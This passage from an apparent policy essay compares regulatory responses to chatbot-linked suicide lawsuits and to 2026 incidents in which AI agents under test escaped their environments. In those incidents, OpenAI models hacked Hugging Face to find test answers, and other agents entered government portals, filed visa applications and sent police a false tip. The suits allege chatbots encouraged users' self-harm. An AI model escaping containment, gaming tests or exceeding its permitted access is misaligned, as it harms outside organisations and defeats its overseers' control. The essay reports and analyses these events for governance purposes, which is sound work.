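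The families also accuse OpenAI of negligence and of failing to warn users about dangers it knew or should have known about. Fortune (2025) reported that seven suits filed on one day in November 2025 accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings. Some plaintiffs also claim negligence per se, in which breaking a law meant to protect people counts as negligence in itself.

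Product liability law developed around physical goods, and Character.AI argued that a chatbot's output was speech, which the First Amendment protects. On 21 May 2025 the federal judge in Garcia's case let most of the claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that its output was speech. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) calls the ruling the first of its kind. However, the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the case settled before a jury could test them or an appeal court could review the ruling.

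In Raine's case, OpenAI mainly disputes that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argues that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. OpenAI also says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family quoted his chats selectively.

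Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own act, which helps defendants. But in California a plaintiff generally has to show only that the product was a substantial factor in the harm, not the sole cause. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore do not rule out OpenAI's liability. They might even hurt its defence if jurors decide that a company hearing about such thoughts should have ended the conversation.

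Suits over users' violence against other people raise a different question, whether the company owed the victims a legal duty. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI answers that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person their patient threatens. A chatbot company has no such professional relationship with its users, but it can sometimes see what they are planning. O'Brien reports that OpenAI considered alerting police about a Canadian user in 2025, months before she killed eight people.

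The two rulings on OpenAI in early 2026 were procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to a death. In February, a San Francisco judge grouped 12 cases so that one court could manage them. OpenAI supported this, while the Raines and Adams's estate opposed it. Grouping the cases reduces the risk of conflicting rulings, but it paused all of them until a new judge took over. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over the Connecticut deaths, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

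State governments may have an easier case to make. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. A state can generally win a lawsuit over misleading claims without proving what caused any particular death.

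### What changed, and how fast

In the table, each lag runs from the death of the teenager named and from the family's lawsuit.

| Response | Counted from | Since the death | Since the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion-chatbot law, May 2025 | Setzer | 14 months | 6 months |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, September 2025 | Setzer | 18 months | 11 months |
| OpenAI's parental controls, September 2025 | Raine | 5½ months | 5 weeks |
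| California's companion-chatbot law, October 2025 | Setzer | 20 months | 12 months |
| Character.AI's limits on under-18s, October 2025 | Setzer | 20 months | 12 months |

The lawsuits seem to have mattered more than the deaths, which were private until the families sued. Garcia also campaigned for the California bill, which a state senator introduced about three months after she sued. Congress had been working on a drug bill for years before Elixir Sulfanilamide, while California's lawmakers started from scratch but still finished within a year.

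New York requires companies to have a way of detecting suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), goes further. A company may not offer a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also

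- tell the user that the chatbot is an AI;
- remind the user at least every three hours to take a break;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the user to engage in sexual conduct.

People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. An earlier version of the bill, summarised by the California State Assembly, would have required independent audits and a count of how often the chatbots themselves brought up suicide. That count would have been more informative about the software, since a high number of referrals could mean that many users are in distress or that the safeguards are working well.

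On the day he signed this law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. It would have barred children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom thought this might amount to a ban, because no company could guarantee that its chatbot met that standard. Illinois had taken a different approach in August 2025 by barring AI from providing therapy.

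Nationally, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, but imposed no new rules. Garcia and Raine's father testified before a Senate subcommittee that September. In October, two senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reported in March that Congress was still debating its latest proposals on children's online safety. Two years after Setzer's death, there was still no national rule in response.

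The companies moved faster. OpenAI's controls let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. A teenager can decline the link or use another account. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its personas. Nolan reports that the families' lawyers worried about how the company would enforce the restriction and how suddenly losing a chatbot would affect teenagers who had become dependent on it.

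### Can anyone tell whether chatbots cause suicides?

Investigators of a chatbot-related death have a written record of everything the chatbot told the person, which is an unusual advantage. The record can show that the chatbot encouraged the person, but not what the person would have done without it. Because lawyers choose which cases to bring, the lawsuits also can't show how often chatbots do harm.

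According to the plaintiffs' petition, ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly American users in August 2025. The American suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000 people a year. If these users were typical of the population and ChatGPT had no effect on them, about 9,500 of them would die by suicide each year. Many of them would have discussed their feelings with ChatGPT, so dozens of lawsuits are not in themselves evidence that it makes suicide more common.

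But the same arithmetic shows that a real effect could easily go unnoticed. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1%, about 95 more Americans would die each year. Nobody could detect that in the yearly figures, since the national total rose by about 1,300 between 2021 and 2022 alone. A 1% decrease would save about 95 people a year, and nobody would know which people had been saved.

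There is some evidence that chatbots help. In a 2024 study, Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 of them said without being prompted that it had stopped them from considering or attempting suicide. The students had chosen to keep using the app, and the study had no comparison group. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues published a randomised trial of the chatbot Therabot. Adults with depression who used it improved more than those on a waiting list. But researchers had designed Therabot for therapy and monitored its conversations, so the result is weak evidence about general assistants.

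In another 2025 study, Ryan McBain and colleagues asked three leading chatbots each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times. The chatbots mostly matched experts' judgement about which questions were very safe or very dangerous to answer, but were inconsistent on those in between. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That makes the families' account of what went wrong more plausible, since many describe conversations that lasted months.

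Randomised trials would give the best evidence, but suicide is so rare that a trial would need roughly three million people in each group for a year to reliably detect a 20% increase. Researchers can measure suicidal thoughts instead. In 2004 the FDA combined 24 trials of antidepressants in more than 4,400 young people and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those taking the drugs and 2% of those taking a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. A chatbot company could run a similar comparison between versions of its software, although giving distressed people a version suspected of being harmful would be unethical.

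It is reasonable to believe that chatbots contributed to some of these deaths, but it is still unclear whether they cause more suicides than they prevent.

### Do the rules match the harm?

Many of the dead were adults using general assistants, although public debate has concentrated on children and companion apps. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths among the first eight suits, all of ChatGPT users, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Gavalas and Soelberg were also adults. Parental controls and age limits could not have helped any of these adults.

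California's companion chatbot law could cover a general assistant with a memory, because it defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. The law's suicide protocol applies to users of all ages. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* predicts uncertainty over which general-purpose products the law covers, so courts may have to decide.

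It is less clear that the required measures would have saved anyone. If the companies' accounts are right, ChatGPT directed Raine to sources of help more than 100 times, and Gemini repeatedly did the same for Gavalas. Gavalas also kept believing that Gemini was conscious after it told him it was an AI. Crisis referrals and reminders that a chatbot isn't human do little if the chatbot then resumes the harmful conversation. The law's requirement to prevent harmful content could address this, but each company writes its own protocol and nobody has to audit it.

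Changing the model itself more directly addresses the cause that the families allege. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. In February 2026, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the grounds that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. No law required either step, so another company can still release a model that flatters its users.

Much stronger intervention would also do harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to 67.7 million Americans, that is about 100,000 people a week. On the earlier estimate, about 180 American users would die by suicide in an average week. Even if the system flagged all 180, fewer than one in 500 of the people flagged would die by suicide that week. Sending the police to everyone flagged would frighten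 many people and teach others to hide what they feel. A company could reasonably contact someone in the fewer cases where the danger looks immediate, but it would still miss some deaths.

The state laws impose fairly light burdens, so they are hard to call excessive, but on the evidence so far they are partly misdirected and probably inadequate. Age limits are more debatable. Nolan cites a 2025 survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions, so closing one service may move many of them to another.

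### A separate question from other AI dangers?

Politicians have mostly treated these deaths as a child-safety problem. California passed its companion-chatbot law two weeks after its law on reporting by frontier AI developers, but the two were separate bills with different supporters and purposes. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order meant to override many state AI laws, but in it he told officials to exempt child-safety laws from their proposal to Congress. That exemption gave states a reason to keep chatbot bills separate from broader AI regulation.

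Utah's bill HB 286 would have made AI developers disclose their plans for both general safety and child protection. Axios reports that the White House called the bill "unfixable", so including child protection did not shield the broader measure from opposition.

The physicist and AI-safety campaigner Max Tegmark is more hopeful. He told Axios that the chatbot cases could lead to compulsory pre-release testing for specific harms and break "the taboo that AI must always be unregulated", though he conceded that such tests would be narrower than some people want. A testing requirement would also give regulators staff and experience they could later apply to other dangers, much as the early drug laws did for the FDA.

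The courts may connect the issues sooner. A ruling that an AI system is a product could apply whether the system harmed a teenager or damaged a hospital's computers. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would classify AI systems in general as products under federal law. The eight states' lawsuits of October 2026 already cite OpenAI's admissions about agents that broke into outside computer systems, alongside claims about children. Iowa also brings a separate claim over how the company tests such agents.

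## What did governments do in 2026 when AI agents broke into outside systems and nobody died?

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and at least one other company broke into outside organisations' computers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, often using the internet. The reaction to the break-ins shows what governments do about a danger from AI when it has injured nobody.

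### The incidents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts over a million AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, by the law professor Klonick (2026), the company suspected a leading AI laboratory. Five days later OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its own models had carried out the break-in, which it called an "unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off, when they left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

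*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the disclosures that followed. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and reported on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations. On 5 August, Meta said one of its models had hacked another company. On 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Irregular, an outside firm that had been running these companies' tests, said Meta's case involved the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed.

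On 24 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not reached any personal information. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before notifying the government, which it did by emailing a general public inbox.

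Some of the later cases were almost farcical. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October.

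There is no agreed count of these incidents. California's governor refers to dozens, while Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites an account that puts them in the tens of thousands. The larger number presumably includes much minor misbehaviour. Anthropic's three break-ins amount to about one in every 47,000 runs it reviewed. At that rate, a company that runs millions of tests would have dozens of break-ins.

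### The response up to December

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Two members of Congress unveil the AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed |
| 3 August | 15 state attorneys general ask OpenAI to preserve its records | Request |
| 20 August | Alabama's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI | Binding on OpenAI |
| Mid-September | California's governor orders new AI safety plans | Binding on state agencies |
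| 29 September | President Trump releases an accord with AI companies | Voluntary |
| 30 September | California's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI | Binding on OpenAI |
| Early October | A White House task force tells developers to disclose incidents immediately | No clear legal basis |
| Mid-October | Three federal agencies publish guidance on incidents | Voluntary |
| October | The European Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic for information | Inquiry under a binding law |
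| 18 November | California officials recommend much stronger state powers | Proposed |

None of the binding steps limits what companies may build or how they may test it. The subpoenas require OpenAI to hand over documents, and the governor's order applies to his own officials.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran unveiled the day after OpenAI's announcement, would do more. It would require companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue to report safety incidents and build the means to shut down, slow or suspend their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Congress had passed no law regulating AI by October, and Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that there was still no federal law clearly requiring companies to report a breakout.

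State prosecutors relied on existing laws. The 15 attorneys general told OpenAI it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws, Dempsey reports, and California's attorney general widened his investigation from the Hugging Face breach to OpenAI's incidents in general.

The White House chose to make agreements with companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. The accord specifies no consequences for a company that breaks it, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). The administration also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for laboratories to report incidents.

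California proposed the most far-reaching measures. In September Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes his order as reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. He also told officials to implement two recently signed laws faster, one on independent organisations that assess AI systems and the other on a register of AI auditors. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the resulting recommendations. They would have the state set standards for every AI company, require independent testing both during training and before release, widen incident reporting, and let officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement,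 in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. All of this needs legislation, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January.

The European Union already had a binding law, the AI Act, which its AI Office has been able to enforce since 2 August. By 6 December the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, a spokesperson said in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could begin in December or January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. But the Act exempts research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute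 whether it covers the breaches.

In public, Australia mainly complained about the delay. Albanese spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, before announcing the breach, and OpenAI later apologised for waiting until it had finished its own investigation.

The companies themselves took the most drastic steps. OpenAI isolated the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face breach, published a technical report and let outside researchers investigate. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had also used several American government websites in unexpected ways, though it found no sign that they had compromised any. The next day it paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, and released a successor in November. No law required the pause or set conditions for ending it.

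OpenAI had also asked for stricter rules. In August it called for California to amend its law on frontier AI developers "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Although the most famous accident was its own, OpenAI may have feared the effects of its competitors' accidents, as the early airlines did.

### Laws that wait for serious harm

Incident-reporting laws for general-purpose AI are new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had them in July 2025. California's SB 53 followed that September. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, it gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois will give developers 72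 hours when they take effect at the start of 2027.

These deadlines apply only if an event counts as an incident. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts if it results in "death or bodily injury". Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law limits that term to dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Copying a reporting agent's statistics or an AI company's test answers falls far short of both thresholds.

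Only one trigger, a model deceiving its developer, requires no actual harm. It applies only if the deception occurs outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A prosecutor might try to argue that the Hugging Face breach qualifies. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the models got past a barrier without deceiving anyone, and that cheating on a test is poor evidence of greater catastrophic risk.

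The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) also seems to have been written mainly for incidents that happen after deployment. Its findings praise incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", but the summer's best-known breaches all happened during testing, before or apart from any release to customers.

New York nearly had a rule that would have applied much more easily to an agent that left its test environment. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", provided the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then signed the bill on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's SB 53. Fischer and Presta find that New York and Illinois now use essentially the same definition as SB 53, and that no breakout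 so far has clearly met it.

The EU's reporting duty has the same weakness. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", in the words of the AI Act that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which DLA Piper (2025) lists:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
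- a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights;
- "serious harm to property or the environment".

The Hugging Face breach arguably did none of these. It took the company time and effort to deal with, but that is hard to call serious harm to property. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches can count, though its guidance is not binding. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office anyway. The office criticised the report as inadequate, even though the law may not have required one.

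Criminal law doesn't easily cover these intrusions. The main American hacking statute requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without permission. A company that ordered such an intrusion would be committing a crime, but Fischer and Presta point out that when an AI system acts by itself, there may be no clear person who intended it.

Lawmakers had some reason to set a high threshold for reporting. They did not know which events would be informative, and an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss the serious ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before governments adopt stricter rules, but also concludes that California must ensure officials get enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 is a poor way to gather evidence if it doesn't cover the year's most informative events. Even the spaceflight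 law, which restricts the FAA until an accident happens, lets it act after a sufficiently dangerous close call.

### How aviation and nuclear power handle near misses

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood when it was safe to descend, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach, and all 92 people aboard died. The government then created a confidential system for reporting close calls. It chose NASA to run the system because pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA, which could take away their licences.

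That system is voluntary, but other aviation reporting is compulsory. American operators must immediately notify the NTSB of certain dangerous events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if everyone lands safely. European law gives pilots, controllers and engineers 72 hours to report events that could endanger an aircraft if left uncorrected. It also restricts how employers and authorities can use the reports against the people who make them.

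Similar rules give American nuclear plants eight hours to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about a condition that "could have prevented" a safety system from doing its job. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer generally doesn't have to report a containment failure if the escaped model hurts nobody.

Nuclear power also shows that reporting incidents isn't enough. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water, as the operators at Three Mile Island did 18 months later. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power, and somebody closed a backup valve in time. The regulator knew about the event, and an engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged his colleagues to warn other plants, but the operators at Three Mile Island never got a clear warning. Somebody has to read the reports, work out which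 ones matter and tell everybody who runs similar equipment.

In October 2026, three American agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, issued guidance that comes much closer to this model than any of the AI statutes do. Hoefer explains that it defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. An event can qualify even if nobody outside the company notices. The guidance also covers control near misses, which are events that did not become incidents but created a foreseeable risk of one, and it gives companies channels for reporting both.

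By this definition, the Hugging Face breach was plainly an incident, and the visa applications probably were too. An agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed could be a near miss. But companies can ignore the guidance, and those that follow it take a legal risk. Hoefer warns that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it would help someone trying to prevent the next breach. OpenAI faces two subpoenas and several state lawsuits, so its lawyers would have good reason to advise caution. The British railway law of 1842 dealt with the same problem by barring courts from using reports of accidents that had hurt nobody.

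### Did the public start demanding rules?

Americans wanted more regulation of AI well before July. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey from February and March, 65% of adults thought the government had done too little. Around the same time, 74% told Quinnipiac University that it was not doing enough (RetailWire, *Majority of Americans Believe Businesses, Gov’t Aren’t Doing Enough on AI Standards*). In June, likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8% (AI Policy Institute, *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

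These numbers depend heavily on how the question is asked. A poll for The Center Square in the first week of June found that only 45% of registered voters thought there was too little regulation, but it also offered "about right" as an answer, which 23% chose. The AI Policy Institute made people choose between two positions and told them that the standards would address risks such as bioweapons. Anyone comparing The Center Square's June figure with another pollster's autumn figure could easily see a surge in demand for regulation that didn't happen.

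It is therefore safer to use questions that the same pollster asked before and after the breaches. The first two rows below come from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The third combines trend figures from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) with its September survey, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

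| View | Before July 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs more regulation | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October) |
| AI is among the top five issues for the president and Congress | 7% (December 2025) | 11% (August), 16% (September), 21% (October) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |

The share of people who wanted more regulation was already high and rose modestly. General pessimism did not rise over the summer, although it had risen 11 points in the year before March. The biggest change was in the share who thought AI was urgent, which tripled but in October was still far below the 61% who chose inflation.

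In August, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had made their first announcements, 11% named AI as a priority, only four points more than eight months earlier. Most of the increase came in the next two months, when Google and Australia made their disclosures. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that, at the same time, the midterm elections were approaching, data centres had become an issue in several races, and leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. The breaches probably contributed to the increase, but the polls can't separate their effect from the effects of these other events.

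In Quinnipiac's September poll, taken after two months of news about agents, 52% of respondents were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more worried about agents doing harm by themselves. In the same poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, so people seem to want much the same rules for different reasons.

Party differences may make those rules harder to pass. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, Democrats and Republicans were two to six points apart on the main safety questions. In September, 53% of Democrats but 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The questions differed, so the larger gap doesn't prove that the parties moved apart. In October, majorities of both parties still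 wanted more regulation.

### Was this a fast response?

Governments paid attention quickly by historical standards. The AI Kill Switch Act appeared as fast as Senator Monroney's aviation bill had after the Maryland collision of 1958, although this time nobody had died. The White House reached its accord 70 days after OpenAI's announcement, slightly less time than Parliament took to legislate after the Armagh rail disaster. Hardly any earlier technology in this history drew a comparable reaction before killing anyone. Three Mile Island is the best precedent, because people also reacted to what that accident suggested about future ones.

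The Maryland and Armagh accidents led to binding laws, but by 6 December, 138 days after OpenAI's announcement, Congress had passed none, and the accord had no penalties. Governments had been quicker to ask questions than to make rules. The delay may be reasonable. Waiting for the results of several investigations is less dangerous than it would have been after Armagh, because there are no imminent deaths to prevent, and a hurried law can be hard to undo.

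Governments could move quickly partly because of earlier work, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. California had a vetoed bill to draw on and an existing law to amend. Before the breaches, the Trump administration had also found a way to restrain AI companies. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models, according to Klonick, and at the government's request OpenAI delayed releasing one of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach. She cites a fellow legal scholar, Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that export controls already work as a kill switch with few protections for the companies.

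### Rogue machines or careless companies?

Klonick thinks lawmakers risk regulating the wrong thing. She argues that OpenAI's announcement described the breach as the work of models so capable and determined that they fought their way out. That made an apology sound like an advertisement, shortly before the company hoped to sell shares to the public. People who fear AI repeated the story because it supported their warnings. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this kind of criticism, which accepts an industry's boasts about its own power, "criti-hype".

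In Klonick's reading, the problem was a company that had turned off safeguards, built a weak test environment and exposed an outsider to harm, with nobody checking its work and no clear liability afterwards. A kill switch is suited to a different problem, a machine that is too powerful. She would require incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain and test their models, security standards for internal testing, and liability for damage to others. She also worries that a poor choice will last, and gives the example of Europe's cookie notices, which people keep because replacing them is too much trouble.

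Later disclosures support much of this. Meta blamed a mistake in setting up its test. Anthropic's and Google's models reached real organisations during hacking exercises, and a properly sealed test would have stopped them whatever they tried. The delays in detection are even better evidence. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching old records, and it took more than two months to notice the false police tip. Better monitoring would have helped in those cases, but a shutdown switch would not have, because Anthropic didn't yet know there was anything to shut down.

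Her account fits the Hugging Face breach less well. She wrote that somebody had "left the door open", but OpenAI had stated the day before that the test environment gave the models no direct access to the internet. The models had to find a way out that OpenAI's engineers did not know existed. This was still a failure of containment, because a company that tests its models' hacking skills should expect them to use those skills. But the models' abilities are also part of the explanation, because the same carelessness is more dangerous with more capable models, and ordinary security standards assume that software inside a system isn't trying to get out.

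The proposals are also less one-sided than her criticism implies. The AI Kill Switch Act would require incident reports, which is the first item on her list. California's recommendations include independent testing during training, which would cover the internal work she says most rules miss. Those parts address what went wrong in 2026. The shutdown powers address it only partly, because somebody must first detect a breach. The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement doesn't address it at all. There may be good reasons for such a cap, but these break-ins have no bearing on them. If the cap becomes law in the same bill, it will resemble Kefauver's requirement that drugs be effective, which Congress passed in the uproar over thalidomide, a drug that worked as a sedative but caused birth defects.

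## What decides whether an accident leads to law, and how far can the cases be trusted?

The table lists 18 cases from the earlier sections by regulatory lag. The outcomes are judgements, and the AI break-ins of 2026 are too recent to include.

| Technology and starting point | First binding national rule | Lag | Deaths by then | Blamed at first | Agency or bill at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
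| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 | FAA order on pilots' procedures, 2018 | 9 days | 189 | Airline and pilots | Agency | Inadequate |
| Antitoxin and vaccine, US, 1901 | Licensing law, 1902 | 8 months | At least 22 | City officials and manufacturers | Neither | Mostly proportionate |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, US, 1937 | Drug law, 1938 | 8½ months | 105 | Manufacturer | Both | Proportionate |
| Thalidomide, US, from the German withdrawal in 1961 | Drug law, 1962 | 10½ months | 17 affected births | Drug companies | Both | Partly misdirected |
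| Nuclear power, US, from Three Mile Island in 1979 | Emergency-planning rules, 1980 | Under 18 months | None confirmed | Operators | Agency | Proportionate |
| Factory robots, Japan, 1981 | Safety rules, 1983 | 2 years | At least 1 | The worker | Agency | Proportionate |
| Self-driving cars, US, 2018 | Crash-reporting order, 2021 | 3 years | 1 pedestrian | The operator | Both | Inadequate |
| Therac-25, US, 1986 | Injury-reporting law, 1990 | 4½ years | 3 | An electrical fault | Agency | Partly proportionate |
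| Cars, Britain, 1896 | Licences and number plates, 1903 | 7 years | Not counted | Nobody | Neither | Inadequate |
| Railways, Britain, 1830 | Inspectorate, 1840 | 10 years | Not counted | Nobody | Neither | Inadequate |
| Aircraft, US, 1908 | Licensing law, 1926 | 18 years | Not counted | A broken propeller | Neither | Proportionate |
| Steamboats, US, 1816 | Inspection law, 1838 | 22 years | Over 700 | Unclear | Neither | Inadequate |
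| Cars, US, 1899 | Vehicle-safety law, 1966 | 67 years | Over 1.5 million | The driver | Neither | Proportionate for people in cars |
| Transfusion, Paris, 1668 | None, but a city court restricted it | – | 2 | The doctor and the widow | Neither | Misdirected |
| Gene therapy, US, 1999 | None, but the FDA halted trials | – | 1 | Researchers | Agency | Proportionate |
| Factory robots, US, 1979 | None specific to robots | 47 years so far | 41 recorded, 1992–2017 | The machine's maker | Agency | Perhaps no rule needed |
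| Commercial spaceflight, US, 2014 | None | 12 years so far | 1 | The builder | Agency, barred from acting | No rule, but the company fixed the fault |
| Chatbots, US, 2024 | None by March 2026, only state laws | Over 2 years | Disputed | Disputed | Agency | Inadequate |

National rules came much sooner where an agency already existed. The median lag was under 18 months for the seven technologies that had an agency and got a rule, and 14 years for the six that got a rule without one. The main exception is the antitoxin law, which Congress passed in eight months without an agency or a bill to build on. Another four technologies had an agency but have never had a national rule of their own. If we count their lags as longer than all the others, the median with an agency rises to about three years, which is still much shorter than 14.

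But the first deaths from technologies without an agency all came before 1910, while the rest came after 1930. By the later period, governments regulated far more of the economy and news travelled faster. These changes may have shortened the lag even without the agencies.

Faster rules were not necessarily better. The FAA issued its 2018 order within days of the crash but left the faulty software in place, while the American laws on aircraft and cars came very late but were fairly sound. No outcome in the table is classed as excessive, although some economists would put the 1962 drug law in that category. Because the table covers only first deaths, it leaves out the most expensive retreats in this history, those from nuclear power in Japan and Germany, which followed a disaster in a mature industry.

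### Research on laws after disasters

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely for a crisis that draws officials' attention to a problem. The political scientist Thomas Birkland defined it narrowly enough to test. His "potential focusing event" is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The harm falls mainly on one place or group. He includes "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will get.

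In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He expected the attention a disaster gets to depend on its news coverage, deaths, damage and scope, among other things, but the type of disaster also mattered. In his lecture slides, he shows earthquakes that changed policy and says that only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, had as much influence on state policy.

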